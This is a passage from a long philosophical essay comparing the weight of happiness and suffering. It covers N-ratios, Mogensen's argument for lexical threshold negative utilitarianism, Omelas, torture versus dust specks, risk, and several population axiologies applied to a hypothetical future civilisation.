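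Ole Martin Moen takes the opposite view in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, arguing that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. This would explain how we can rank a mild pleasure above a mild pain. But we can't add them up from a ranking alone, because we would also need to know how far each is from zero.

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure and displeasure in units of roughly the smallest change a person can notice, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has developed the idea. If someone in pain is twenty units below neutral and someone happy is ten units above it, the pain is twice as great as the happiness by this measure.

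Knutsson objects that Adam may notice twice as many steps as Bob because he is better at telling his experiences apart, without suffering any more. An engineer could build a mind that noticed extremely small steps, and Knutsson would be reluctant to say that it felt vastly more pleasure or pain than we do. Tännsjö accepts that more sensitive beings count for more, and thinks a hedonist should not object. The unit is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how many steps lie between a burning man's experience and a neutral one, and a fish can't report the steps it notices.

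The online commentator Benthamite proposes another unit, based on the brains that a fixed number of elementary particles could form. The happiest of these brains counts as one unit of happiness, and the most miserable counts as one unit of suffering. But this definition gives us no reason to think the two brains are equally far from neutral. Measuring brain activity wouldn't settle that either, because we would first have to decide which activity in one brain matches which activity in another.

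We could also define the unit by what is worth choosing. Parfit suggests that a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both over neither, as when the view from a mountain is worth enduring the cold at the top. On this definition, a pleasure and a pain are equal when they exactly make up for each other. Everyone's N-ratio is then 1, and any disagreement about values becomes a disagreement about how large the pleasures and pains are.

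Knutsson says that his comparisons of amounts of happiness and suffering are partly value judgements. Tomasik openly chooses his numbers to reflect how much he cares about each experience: "It's my party, and I'll use the numbers I want to." Instead of adding anything up, we could compare whole futures and say which one we prefer. Using numbers makes it easier to notice when our judgements conflict, but it doesn't turn those judgements into measurements.

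### Whether a high N-ratio is coherent

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2013) objects to the view that suffering counts more than happiness by some finite factor, because the two have no common unit. He can think of only two ways to put them on one scale. The first is to measure both by their moral value, but then a unit of suffering is exactly as bad as a unit of happiness is good, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. The second is to measure both by how much they affect a person's own welfare.

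Ord thinks the second option has absurd results. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Each person would be better off, but anyone with an N-ratio above 2 must say the trade makes the world worse. They might have to disapprove of a hungry man who stays to watch the end of a film, even though he is right that the film is worth the hunger for him.

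Knutsson replies that the lack of a common unit is just as much of a problem for people who claim to give happiness and suffering equal weight, because they too need to know which amounts are equal. He also distinguishes two places where the extra weight could enter. It could enter into a person's own welfare, if suffering is worse for them than the same amount of happiness is good for them. A trade that benefits the hungry man is then good for the world too, since his welfare already includes the extra weight on his hunger. The weight could also be added afterwards, in moving from each person's welfare to the value of the world. Ord's objection applies only to this second view, and it concerns trades in which the people who suffer also benefit. The worked future contains no such trades.

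### Whether the asymmetry is only human biology

Some people have a high N-ratio because extreme suffering seems much stronger than any pleasure. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, observes that for most of us, no emotional experience is worth enduring torture for the same length of time. He credits Carl Shulman with the evolutionary explanation that one injury can reduce an animal's fitness far more than any single success can increase it. Shulman later gave this explanation with Bostrom.

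Shulman used this explanation to argue that our intuitions may mislead us. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), he imagines two kinds of computing hardware: "hedonium", which produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium", which does the same for pain. Since neither has to keep an animal alive, he expects by default that they would be equally efficient. One commenter objected that pain is easy to produce by stimulating a nerve, while pleasure is hard to produce. Shulman replied that this is because evolution connected pain directly to easily detected damage, and a designer would not have to copy that connection.

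Knutsson (2017) finds the claim of equal efficiency hard to assess without a definition of the units. He compares it to asking whether a joule could produce more units of fear, or "fearons", than units of pride, or "pridons". He also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. Even if Shulman is right about efficiency, pain could still be capable of greater intensity, because hedonium might produce its total as an enormous number of mild pleasures.

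To judge whether pleasure can be as intense as pain, Tomasik lists what happens in the brain and body during each. Many of the items have obvious opposites. An animal in pain learns to avoid what it just did and tries to end the experience, while an animal feeling pleasure learns to repeat what it did and tries to prolong the experience. The hormones and bodily changes don't mirror each other as neatly, but Tomasik doubts they are most of what matters. He concludes that a mind could probably have pleasures as intense as torture.

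If that is right, future happiness could be much more intense than human experience suggests, and the E-ratio should be higher. But in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding argues that if overwhelming pain helped animals compete in the past, it could also help artificial minds compete with each other. So the possibility of equally intense pleasures doesn't show that they will be common.

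Whether the N-ratio should also fall is a separate question. Tomasik says that he would refuse a million years of "superhappiness" in return for an hour of "supersuffering", which implies an N-ratio of nearly nine billion, measured by time. Shulman suspects that Tomasik would give less priority to suffering if he had experienced both extremes. Tomasik agrees that this might happen but doesn't see why he should want it to. Intense happiness would strongly motivate him to seek more of it, just as a suitable change to his brain could make him care intensely about patriotism or paperclips. He regards such a change as a corruption of his values, much as a pacifist would regard the effect of a pill that made him want to kill.

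He adds that evolution also explains why people value variety, since animals that got bored explored more and ate a wider range of food. Few people stop valuing variety when they learn this. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a value, but a less convincing reason to avoid learning what extreme happiness is like. Tomasik says that a painful illness in his teens plausibly contributed to his horror of extreme pain. If the illness taught him something about how bad suffering is, extreme happiness might also teach him something about how good happiness is. If both experiences only changed his motivations, it is unclear why he should trust the first change more than the second.

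Vinding points out that most people also haven't experienced the worst suffering, so inexperience could bias them in either direction. He cites Metzinger's suggestion that evolution has given us an "existence bias", which makes us want to go on living almost no matter what and might lead us to overestimate how much suffering happiness can make up for. We don't know how strong these biases are, so we can't tell which way to correct our judgements overall.

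A better test is to compare pleasures and pains that people know well and that seem equally intense. DiGiovanni reports that even then, the happiness doesn't usually seem to him worth the suffering. Tomasik thinks it would be wrong to give Bob a mild headache for a minute so that Alice can enjoy an ice cream she doesn't crave, but not wrong to do so to spare her a two-minute headache. Evolution hasn't given us pleasures as intense as torture, but that can't explain this judgement, since neither experience is extreme. However, the judgement may come partly from a general reluctance to harm one person for another's benefit, and calling a pleasure and a pain "equally intense" again assumes a common scale.

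These familiar cases also support only a modest N-ratio. Tomasik begins to feel that about a thousand moderately happy experiences can outweigh one moderately bad one, and he would accept someone's stubbed toe to give a couple an extra week of honeymoon. An N-ratio of 2 or 10 would be enough to explain the judgement about Bob's headache, and it would leave the people's total in the worked future strongly positive. That total turns negative only if the N-ratio is above 1,000. The main support for a ratio that high comes from reactions to torture and burning alive, where our inability to imagine an equally intense pleasure is most likely to mislead us.

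## Whether any happiness can outweigh the worst suffering

Someone who would accept one life of agony for every thousand flourishing lives has a finite N-ratio, and so does someone who would require a billion. Other people hold a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering. The name comes from dictionary order, which sorts words by their first letter and uses later letters only to break ties. Someone with a lexical view likewise compares two futures by their worst suffering first, and considers everything else only if the futures tie.

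Knutsson distinguishes this view from the claim that some suffering is worse than any amount of milder suffering, as torture might be worse than any amount of mild discomfort. He finds both plausible, but a person can hold one without the other. A negative utilitarian who adds up all suffering will say that enough headaches are worse than torture, and that no happiness makes up for either.

Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, collects other reasons for refusing such trades. Richard Ryder thinks that a person's happiness can make up for their own suffering, but never for someone else's. Schopenhauer saw no point in asking whether the world contains more good than evil, since "the mere existence of evil decides the matter". Vinding argues that people who believe in outweighing should explain what they mean by it. For example, if a crowd in the Colosseum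 enjoys watching a man's torture, and the man thinks that nothing could make up for it, they should explain in what sense the crowd's pleasure does. Vinding finds that classical utilitarians have said little in reply. This complaint is fair, but the claim that no amount of happiness is ever enough is a strong one and also needs an argument.

### Mogensen's argument

In *The weight of suffering*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) derives a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, from five principles that each look plausible. He doesn't endorse this conclusion, and he asks what we would have to give up to avoid it. Southan notes in *Summary*, a plain-language version of the paper, that Mogensen finds the conclusion counterintuitive.

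The conclusion is that a tortured life can be so bad that adding even one such life makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives are added with it or how good they are. Mogensen calls this "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism", a name he takes from Ord. The view concerns whole lives, so an otherwise wonderful life of 80 years that includes an hour of torture needn't be that bad.

Three of the principles concern the structure of comparisons between populations:

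- Completeness: for any two populations, one is better than the other or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if one population is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Separability: adding the same unaffected people to both populations doesn't change which is better.

The other two principles are about bad lives. The first, which we can call the "torture premise", is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. It contradicts what the philosophers Erik Carlson and Tim Mulgan call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, a counterpart to Parfit's repugnant conclusion about happy lives. In Mulgan's version, for any ten billion people in lifelong, excruciating agony, there is a worse population of vastly many people whose lives are almost worth living. The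 second, the "outweighing premise", is that enough bad lives, even ones almost worth living, outweigh any good lives added with them.

Let *T* be one tortured life and *L* one barely bad life. The sign ≻ means "is better than" and ≽ means "is at least as good as". The proof begins by showing that a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. Suppose it isn't. By completeness, one tortured life is then at least as good as some number *k* of barely bad lives:

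*T* ≽ *kL*

Separability lets us add a tortured life to both sides, or *k* barely bad lives to both sides:

2*T* ≽ *kL* + *T*, and *kL* + *T* ≽ 2*kL*

By transitivity, 2*T* ≽ 2*kL*. If *k* is a thousand, repeating these steps eventually shows that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion barely bad ones. But if ten billion is the number in the torture premise, that many tortured lives must be worse than any number of barely bad lives. The supposition was therefore false, and *nL* ≻ *T* for every number *n*.

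Now take any existing population *X* and any population *Y* of good lives. According to the outweighing premise, there is some number *n* for which

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *nL*

Since *nL* ≻ *T*, separability gives

*X* + *Y* + *nL* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *T*

and by transitivity

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *T*

Enough barely bad lives outweigh all the happiness in *Y*. One tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives together, so it also outweighs all the happiness in *Y*.

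The proof is valid, but its two premises about bad lives appeal to opposite intuitions. The torture premise attracts people who think small bads never add up to a terrible one, while the outweighing premise attracts people who think small bads add up without limit, until they outweigh any good. Someone can consistently believe both premises, but their reason for believing one will often be a reason to doubt the other.

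### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and he finds separability almost as compelling. Without separability, whether we should add people to the world could depend on lives in places and times we can't affect. Parfit made the same point when he said that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

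Completeness is easier to doubt, since two populations may be neither equally good nor one better than the other. But the proof needs completeness only to get from many tortured lives to one. Without it, the remaining principles still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. If that number is ten billion, as in Mulgan's example, it is small compared with the number of people who may live in the future. Mogensen cites a conservative estimate of 10^28 expected future people. The expected number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life were less than one in a billion billion.

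Someone who rejects the torture premise can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion instead. Classical utilitarians already do, since enough lives at −0.1 have a lower total welfare than ten billion lives of agony, however bad the agony is. Some philosophers can't see why the conclusion is repugnant, and Mogensen suggests that his argument gives everyone else a reason to judge classical utilitarianism less harshly.

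We can also reject both the torture premise and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, but only by giving up completeness. Suppose that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as some number of barely bad lives, say a trillion. Adding one more barely bad life makes the second population worse, so the tortured lives are now strictly better, which is the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid it, we must say that the two populations can't be ranked. Mogensen shows that, if we keep his other principles, a future containing enough tortured lives is then never better than no future at all, however many blissful lives it also contains. This is a weaker claim than that such a future is worse than none, but it is unlikely to satisfy anyone who wanted to say that such a future could be good.

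The last way out is to reject the outweighing premise and hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones. Lexical total utilitarianism implies this. It describes each life with two numbers, (*a*, *b*), where *a* measures how the life goes in important respects, such as autonomy or meaning, and *b* measures its more trivial goods and bads. We add up each number separately across lives and compare the totals for *a* first. A barely bad life has an *a* of zero and a negative *b*.

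In the worked future, we could give each flourishing person (1, 0), each person in agony (−1, 0) and each small wild animal (0, −0.1). Without the digital workers, the total is (10^20 − 10^17, −10^22). The future is good because the first number is positive, and it would remain good with a trillion times as many animals. A single tortured life would be worse than any number of these animals' lives, but enough flourishing lives could outweigh the tortured life.

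This preserves the torture premise and avoids the lexical view. However, it requires us to decide whose lives contain anything deep enough to count, and the verdict on the future depends heavily on that decision. If an animal's terror before death gives it even a slightly negative *a*, say a hundredth of the value that agony gives a person, the total for *a* becomes about −9 × 10^20 and the future is terrible.

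Mogensen thinks the outweighing premise may also determine whether today's world is good on balance. Most animals are small and short-lived, and he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that most of them have lives not worth living. But if their lives are bad, they may be only slightly bad, because many die so young that they are barely conscious. He thinks the same may be true of chickens raised for meat. If enough slightly bad lives always outweigh good ones, the number of these animals could easily make the world bad. If not, an optimist who agrees about how all these animals feel can still say that the best human lives outweigh theirs.

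### The child in Omelas

Some people find a lexical view plausible even without a proof. In Ursula Le Guin's 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on keeping one child starving in a locked room. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few leave for good, and many readers sympathise with them. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld takes a similar reaction to an earlier example by William James as support for the view that no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering.

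Mogensen thinks the wrong that the citizens do to the child better explains the reaction. They use an innocent person as a means to their own happiness, and someone can refuse to take part without believing that Omelas is worse than an empty world. Leaving doesn't help the child, so it makes more sense as a way of avoiding complicity than as an attempt to improve the world.

Mogensen tests this by changing the story. Suppose the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy Omelas as a side effect. He no longer feels that the city's happiness fails to justify letting her suffering continue. Mayerfeld says he still has his own intuition when nobody uses the suffering as a means.

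Mogensen's version isn't a clean test either, because the rescue would ruin the lives of people who already exist, and we may object to that for reasons unrelated to the value of their happiness. Vinding prefers a case in which nobody exists yet and we can create a paradise by imposing suffering on one being. This removes any bias in favour of the status quo, but the word "imposing" again suggests that we would be wronging a victim.

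A clearer test would not involve anyone's actions. Suppose you learn that a distant galaxy either stayed empty or, by chance, came to contain a vast, happy civilisation and one child whose lifelong misery nobody there could prevent. Which would you hope had happened? Someone who hopes the galaxy stayed empty probably holds a lexical view, while someone who hopes for the civilisation probably doesn't, even if they would walk away from Omelas.

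### Whether lexical views favour extinction

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with his conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable. On his view, if even one future person will have a tortured life, it would be better if nobody else ever came into existence. Critics have long made a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, since the surest way to minimise suffering would be to end all sentient life.

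Mogensen offers two replies. The first is that we could set the threshold so low that we are unsure whether anyone will ever live a life that bad. That weakens the case for extinction, but it also makes the view less relevant to the futures that worry people, because a life of ordinary torture might not be bad enough to count. The second is that the conclusion only ranks populations and doesn't settle what anyone should do. We may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on whether doing so makes the total population better. Such reasons could explain why it would be wrong to end the world, but they don't change the result of the balance test, which concerns only how good a future is.

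Vinding replies that ending the world would also cause other bad things, such as premature deaths, frustrated preferences and rights violations. Someone can object to these without thinking that happiness cancels out suffering. But if torture has lexical priority over everything else, one tortured life still outranks all of them. The reply works better for someone who gives premature death or rights violations the same priority as torture.

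Lexical views also aren't the only ones that can favour an empty world. Vinding cites David Pearce's "pinprick argument", in which the world's happiness and suffering would balance exactly if it weren't for one extra pinprick. A classical utilitarian must then agree that it would be better to destroy the world than to allow the pinprick. And if the only alternative were a thousand people in torture forever, with no happiness anywhere, most people would probably prefer that all life end painlessly. A lexical view differs in favouring an empty world over one in which nearly everyone is blissfully happy, and these cases don't make that easier to accept.

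### Whether utilitarians can hold a lexical view

Utilitarians can accept a lexical view. If they measured all welfare with ordinary numbers, a large enough positive number would outweigh any negative one, but utilitarianism doesn't require them to represent the badness of torture with an ordinary number. They can add up welfare in another way while still judging outcomes only by their total welfare and counting everyone equally.

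Suppose we describe each world with a pair (*S*, *H*), where *S* is the number of lives that contain catastrophic suffering and *H* is the balance of all other happiness and suffering. To combine two groups of people, we add their values of *S* and their values of *H*. The better world is the one with the lower *S*, or the higher *H* if *S* is equal. This method is impartial, adds up everyone's welfare, and ranks every pair of worlds. Yet it ranks (0, 0) above (1, 10^20), and no increase in *H* can change that.

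A person can hold a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness outweighs the worst suffering, without contradicting the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem says that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions acts as if they were maximising the expected value of an ordinary number. One of the conditions, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. If A is a wonderful world, B is a mediocre one and C contains catastrophic suffering, a person with a lexical view may think that B is better than any gamble with even a tiny chance of C, in which case her preferences violate continuity and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

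This shows only that utilitarians can hold a lexical view. A further argument that they should hold one starts with a perfectly rational and self-interested person who will experience everyone's life in turn. What is best for her is also best according to a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain. If we are convinced that she would refuse 70 years of the worst conceivable torture no matter how much happiness followed, we should conclude that no happiness can outweigh that much suffering.

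But our confidence about her choice may be weak evidence. We can't imagine 10^20 years of bliss, and it probably feels to us much like a million years of bliss. A person who refuses both may have a very high but finite N-ratio. We also have to predict the choice of someone who knows exactly what the torture and the bliss would feel like, and we know neither.

### Where the threshold lies

Anyone who holds a lexical view must also say how bad suffering has to be before happiness can't outweigh it. If a broken hip is enough, then preventing one broken hip matters more than any amount of happiness, and the view is close to negative utilitarianism in practice. If only the worst torture is enough, the view still lets happiness outweigh almost limitless suffering just below the threshold.

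Suppose that you can choose between two packages:

- 70 years of suffering above the threshold, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives.
- The same suffering for one hour less, followed by a trillion human lives and a trillion pig lives, all spent in suffering just below the threshold.

Anyone who gives absolute priority to preventing suffering above the threshold must choose the second package. Few people will find this choice easier to accept than the idea that happiness can outweigh torture.

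A defender might say that the threshold isn't as abrupt as it looks, because the happiness needed to make up for suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is at an intensity of 10, and that suffering of intensity *s* requires *s*/(10 − *s*) units of happiness. Suffering of 5 requires one unit, suffering of 9 requires nine, suffering of 9.99 requires 999, and no amount is enough at 10. The requirement therefore doesn't jump from small to infinite. But this reply doesn't help us choose between the two packages, since the second contains no happiness and the choice depends on how we compare one kind of suffering with another. It also isn't clear why the requirement should rise without limit rather than just become very large.

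In *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, Vinding (2020) objects to examples in which the threshold depends on a physical stimulus, such as the temperature of a scorching object. He thinks it should depend on how intense or disagreeable the experience is. This matters if a slightly hotter object can cause much worse pain. If suffering just above the threshold always felt much worse than suffering just below it, the choice between the packages would be less strange. But a critic can describe the steps in terms of felt intensity too. The defender then has to claim that suffering can't increase gradually across the threshold, a claim about the mind that nobody has shown to be true.

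### From torture to dust specks

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related problem famous by asking whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. He thinks the dust specks would be worse. The blog post *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends this answer with a sequence of small steps.

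It would surely be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit) than for one person to be in agony in water at 200 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 people to be in water at 199.98 degrees. If every step makes things worse, we eventually reach a vast number of people in water that is only mildly uncomfortable, and this must be worse than the one person's agony. Getting down to 110 degrees takes 9,000 steps, so the last group would contain about 10^18,000 people.

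We can also shorten the pain while keeping its intensity the same. A pain that lasts ten minutes seems less bad than 100,000 pains of equal intensity that each last one second less. Someone who rejects the conclusion must therefore say that, at some point, a tiny reduction in either intensity or duration outweighs any increase in the number of victims.

They could give up transitivity instead and say that each step makes things worse but the last group is still better off than the first person. Bentham's Bulldog objects that people with such preferences can lose money forever. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, you would pay a penny to exchange B for A, another to exchange A for C, and a third to exchange C for B. You would then have B again and three pennies less.

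In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) uses a result by the philosophers Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to try to avoid both problems. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second isn't. We can then order four bads by severity: a stubbed toe, one second of torment, two seconds, and three seconds. Enough stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment, enough one-second torments are worse than a two-second torment, and enough two-second torments are worse than a three-second one. There is no abrupt break between one bad and the next, yet no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds of torment. Mayerfeld holds a similar view, that extreme suffering takes priority over mild suffering if the extreme suffering lasts long enough.

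The first half of Mogensen's proof shows a drawback that is missing from Vinding's example. If a million stubbed toes are at least as bad as one second of torment, then separability implies that three million are at least as bad as three seconds. A defender who accepts the first claim but rejects the second has to give up separability, perhaps by saying that each extra stubbed toe adds less badness than the one before. How bad your stubbed toe is would then depend on how many other people had stubbed theirs. Bentham's Bulldog finds this hard to believe about dust specks, since it is unclear why an irritated eye should matter less because of irritated eyes in distant galaxies.

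Thornley reaches a similar result about happy lives in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. On the lexical views he considers, either some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or many populations can't be ranked against each other. As the title indicates, he also finds a dilemma for Archimedean views, on which a large enough quantity can always make up for a loss of quality. So a lexical view's difficulty with small steps in quality isn't by itself a reason to prefer an Archimedean view.

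One commenter on the blog post replies that agony is different in kind from mild discomfort. The commenter argues that a trillion low-frequency radio waves can't knock an electron out of place the way a single gamma ray can, and that the brain processes torture differently from a speck of dust. This shows that many small discomforts can't cause an agony, but it leaves open the disputed question of whether they can together be as bad as one.

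Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that our intuitions about enormous numbers are reliable, since people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. This is an equally good reason to distrust the intuitions that no number of dust specks could be worse than torture and that no number of happy lives could outweigh torture.

The argument from small steps gives a reason to doubt the torture premise, and so Mogensen's argument for the lexical view, but it doesn't refute the view itself. A negative utilitarian can accept that enough dust specks are worse than torture and still deny that happiness makes up for any of them. But someone who thinks that happiness can outweigh mild suffering but not extreme suffering faces a version of the same argument. Suppose that a large happy population can just outweigh a certain torment. If we make the torment imperceptibly worse and the happy population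 a trillion times larger, they must say that the whole has gone from good to bad.

### Small risks of torture

Lexical views are also hard to apply when we don't know what will happen. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that anyone who gives one consideration absolute priority must choose among three ways of handling a risk, all of them bad. His examples concern punishing the innocent and creating great art, but we can apply the same reasoning to an action that would make many people happy and might also lead to a tortured life.

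- If any chance of a tortured life is enough to rule out the action, almost everything we do is ruled out, or at least we should always choose whichever option makes such a life least likely. Even a choice between two flavours of ice cream would depend on which was slightly less likely to lead to torture, and only then on taste.
- If only certainty is enough, the priority never matters, because we are never completely certain.
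- If the chance has to exceed some limit, such as 1 percent, two actions that are each permissible can be forbidden together. If each carries an independent risk of 0.9 percent, doing both carries a risk of about 1.8 percent.

A defender could apply the limit to whole series of actions. Huemer replies that if we gave absolute priority to not punishing the innocent, this would forbid almost any criminal justice system. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of punishing an innocent person, and juries convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000. A million convictions would still almost certainly include an innocent person.

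Another option is to limit the risk to each individual. In Huemer's counterexample the limit is 10 percent, and a soldier can end a war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier can also end it by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent residents. The rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city, because no resident faces more than a 10 percent risk. The worked future raises the same problem. If people can't know in advance who will be unlucky, each has only about a one in a thousand chance of lifelong agony. A limit of 1 percent per person would permit this future, even though 10^17 people are certain to suffer.

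More recently, some decision theorists have tried to defend lexical priority by describing outcomes with several numbers and ignoring risks below a minimum probability. But anyone who sets such a minimum must decide how to group risks, as in the earlier example of the hundred digital worker designs that each had a 1 percent chance of sentience.

Some defenders accept that even the smallest risk of such suffering matters more than any happiness. They argue that a one in ten billion chance of torture, in return for one certain life of bliss, looks acceptable only until we repeat the trade ten billion times. We should then expect about one life of torture and ten billion lives of bliss, a trade they have already refused. Bentham's Bulldog uses the same repetition to argue that enough stubbed toes are worse than torture. It seems obviously better to prevent everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe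 than to prevent a vanishingly small chance of one torture. If this is true on every planet, it should also be true across enough planets for the small chances to add up to about one torture. On both arguments, we must accept or reject the small risk and the large trade together. The two sides disagree only about which intuition to trust, and intuitions about tiny probabilities have a poor record as well.

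Huemer proposes giving every consideration a finite weight. If certain torture provides a reason of weight *W*, a probability *p* of torture provides a reason of weight *p* × *W*. This avoids the paradoxes and still allows *W* to be immense. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* observes that someone can treat extreme suffering as lexically worse in practice without believing it in theory. A person who thinks that 10^50 flourishing lives could just make up for one life of agony will reject the future in the worked example as firmly as any lexical theorist. She can also handle risk in the ordinary way, so she seems to lose nothing by keeping the weight finite except the conviction that no amount of happiness could outweigh some suffering.

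### One tortured life in the worked future

To apply Mogensen's conclusion to the worked future, let the existing population *X* be empty and let *Y* be the 10^20 flourishing people. The table shows how the main positions judge this future, assuming lifelong agony counts as a tortured life. The last column adds the small wild animals, assuming they have the same moral weight as humans and that their lives are only just bad. The digital workers are left out.

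| Position | People only | People and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical view | Worse than nothing | Worse than nothing |
| Ten billion tortured lives outweigh any happiness | Worse than nothing | Worse than nothing |
| Tortured and barely bad lives can't be ranked | Not better than nothing | Not better than nothing |
| Classical utilitarianism | Better than nothing | Worse than nothing |
| Lexical total utilitarianism | Better than nothing | Better than nothing |

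For the third position, the table assumes that 10^17 tortured lives are enough to make the comparison impossible.

Suppose the civilisation then cures all but one of the 10^17 people in agony and has no animals or digital workers. Now 10^20 people flourish and one person suffers. On the lexical view, this future is far better than the previous one but still worse than nothing, and it would be even if the civilisation spread to a trillion more galaxies where everyone was happy. A future can therefore count as dominated by suffering even if it contains less suffering than a single day on Earth.

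## How lives are added up, and views that refuse to add

How we combine the value of different lives matters a great deal on most views, but hardly at all on a lexical view, because a single life of agony can make a future worse than nothing. A population axiology is a theory that ranks populations of different sizes. Classical utilitarians use the simplest one, the total view, and many rival theories began as attempts to avoid one of its implications.

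### Five rules

Let *N* be the number of people in a population and *A* their average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give formulas for four common rules:

- On the total view, a population's value is *N* × *A*, the sum of everyone's welfare.
- On the average view, its value is *A*.
- On a critical-level view, its value is *N* × (*A* − *c*). The critical level *c* is the welfare above which an extra life improves the world, and supporters usually set it above zero.
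- On a variable-value view, its value is *A* × *g*(*N*), where *g* grows with the population, but by less and less, and never exceeds some maximum.

The Asymmetry is the claim that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral. The simplest rule that fits it adds up the welfare of new lives whose welfare is below zero and counts every other new life as zero.

The table applies all five rules to the people in the worked future, leaving out the animals and digital workers. The critical level is 0.5. For the variable-value view, *g*(*N*) is *N*/(1 + *N*/10^12), which is close to *N* for a population of ten billion but never exceeds a trillion. Each view has its own units, so we can compare figures only within a row.

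| View | The worked future's people | A thousand times as many, in the same proportions | A thousand times as many flourishing, the same number in agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +10^20 | +10^23 | +10^23 |
| Critical level | +5 × 10^19 | +5 × 10^22 | +5 × 10^22 |
| Average | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999998 |
| Variable value | 0.998 × 10^12 | 0.998 × 10^12 | 0.999998 × 10^12 |
| Asymmetry | −10^17 | −10^20 | −10^17 |

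On the total view, this future is good if fewer than half the people are in agony and bad if more than half are, and a larger population magnifies the total either way. On the average view only the share in agony matters, and on the Asymmetry only the number of bad lives does. If a civilisation cut the rate of agony from one in a thousand to one in a million while growing a thousandfold, its value would rise a thousandfold on the total view, by only about 0.2 percent on the average view, and not at all on the Asymmetry.

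The Asymmetry and the lexical view both imply that an empty world is better than one with a single miserable person and any number of happy ones, but for different reasons. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry denies only that adding new happy people counts in a future's favour, and can still think that happiness outweighs suffering for people who already exist, or within one person's life. The simple rule gives the same value, zero, to 10^20 new people who flourish and to 10^20 new people whose lives are barely worth living, though few people would be indifferent between those futures.

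None of these rules counts inequality as bad in itself, but Tarsney and Thomas describe one that does. It subtracts a penalty based on the average gap in welfare between pairs of people. In the worked future that gap is about 0.004, because nearly every pair consists of two flourishing people. Even at the largest weight the rule allows, the penalty is about 2 × 10^17, or 0.2% of the total, so an egalitarian of this kind would still call the future very good.

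### Lives outside the comparison

We can't use the average view to judge whether the worked future is better than an empty world, because an empty world has no average welfare. If we instead compare the worked future with a world in which the past happened and nothing followed, the answer depends on how well past lives went.

That can produce strange results. Suppose the 3 × 10^27 insects in the earlier estimate all had a welfare of −0.1 and counted as much as people, and that we ignore all other past lives. In the whole future from the worked example, including its animals and sentient digital workers, the bad outweighs the good by a factor of 110, and average welfare is about −0.099. Because this is slightly higher than −0.1, the average view implies that this future improves the world.

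Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general result about such "background populations", meaning everyone whose life is the same whatever we choose. As the background grows, the average view comes to rank our options as a critical-level view does, with the critical level set at the background's average. In the insect example, the critical level is −0.1, so the animals and workers add nothing, each flourishing person adds 1.1, and the future is worth about +1.1 × 10^20.

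On the average view, counting past lives can make the number of new people matter. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or create *n* new people at 1.5. If only these people count, raising the existing people is better however large *n* is, because creating new people can never bring the average above 1.5. But if a trillion past beings with neutral lives also count, raising the existing people gives an average of about 0.020 and creating ten billion new people gives about 0.025, so creating them is better.

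Mogensen notes that critics usually raise this dependence on unaffected lives as an objection to average and variable-value views, as Parfit did with his remark about Egyptology. The dependence also means that nobody can apply the average view to a future without first estimating how many beings have ever lived and how they fared, which brings back the uncertainty about insects.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

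Many people would accept these difficulties to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view's best-known problem. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius 2013) quotes Parfit's original claim that, for any population of at least ten billion very well-off people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. For example, 10^20 people at +1 each have a total welfare of 10^20, while 10^23 people at +0.01 each have 10^21.

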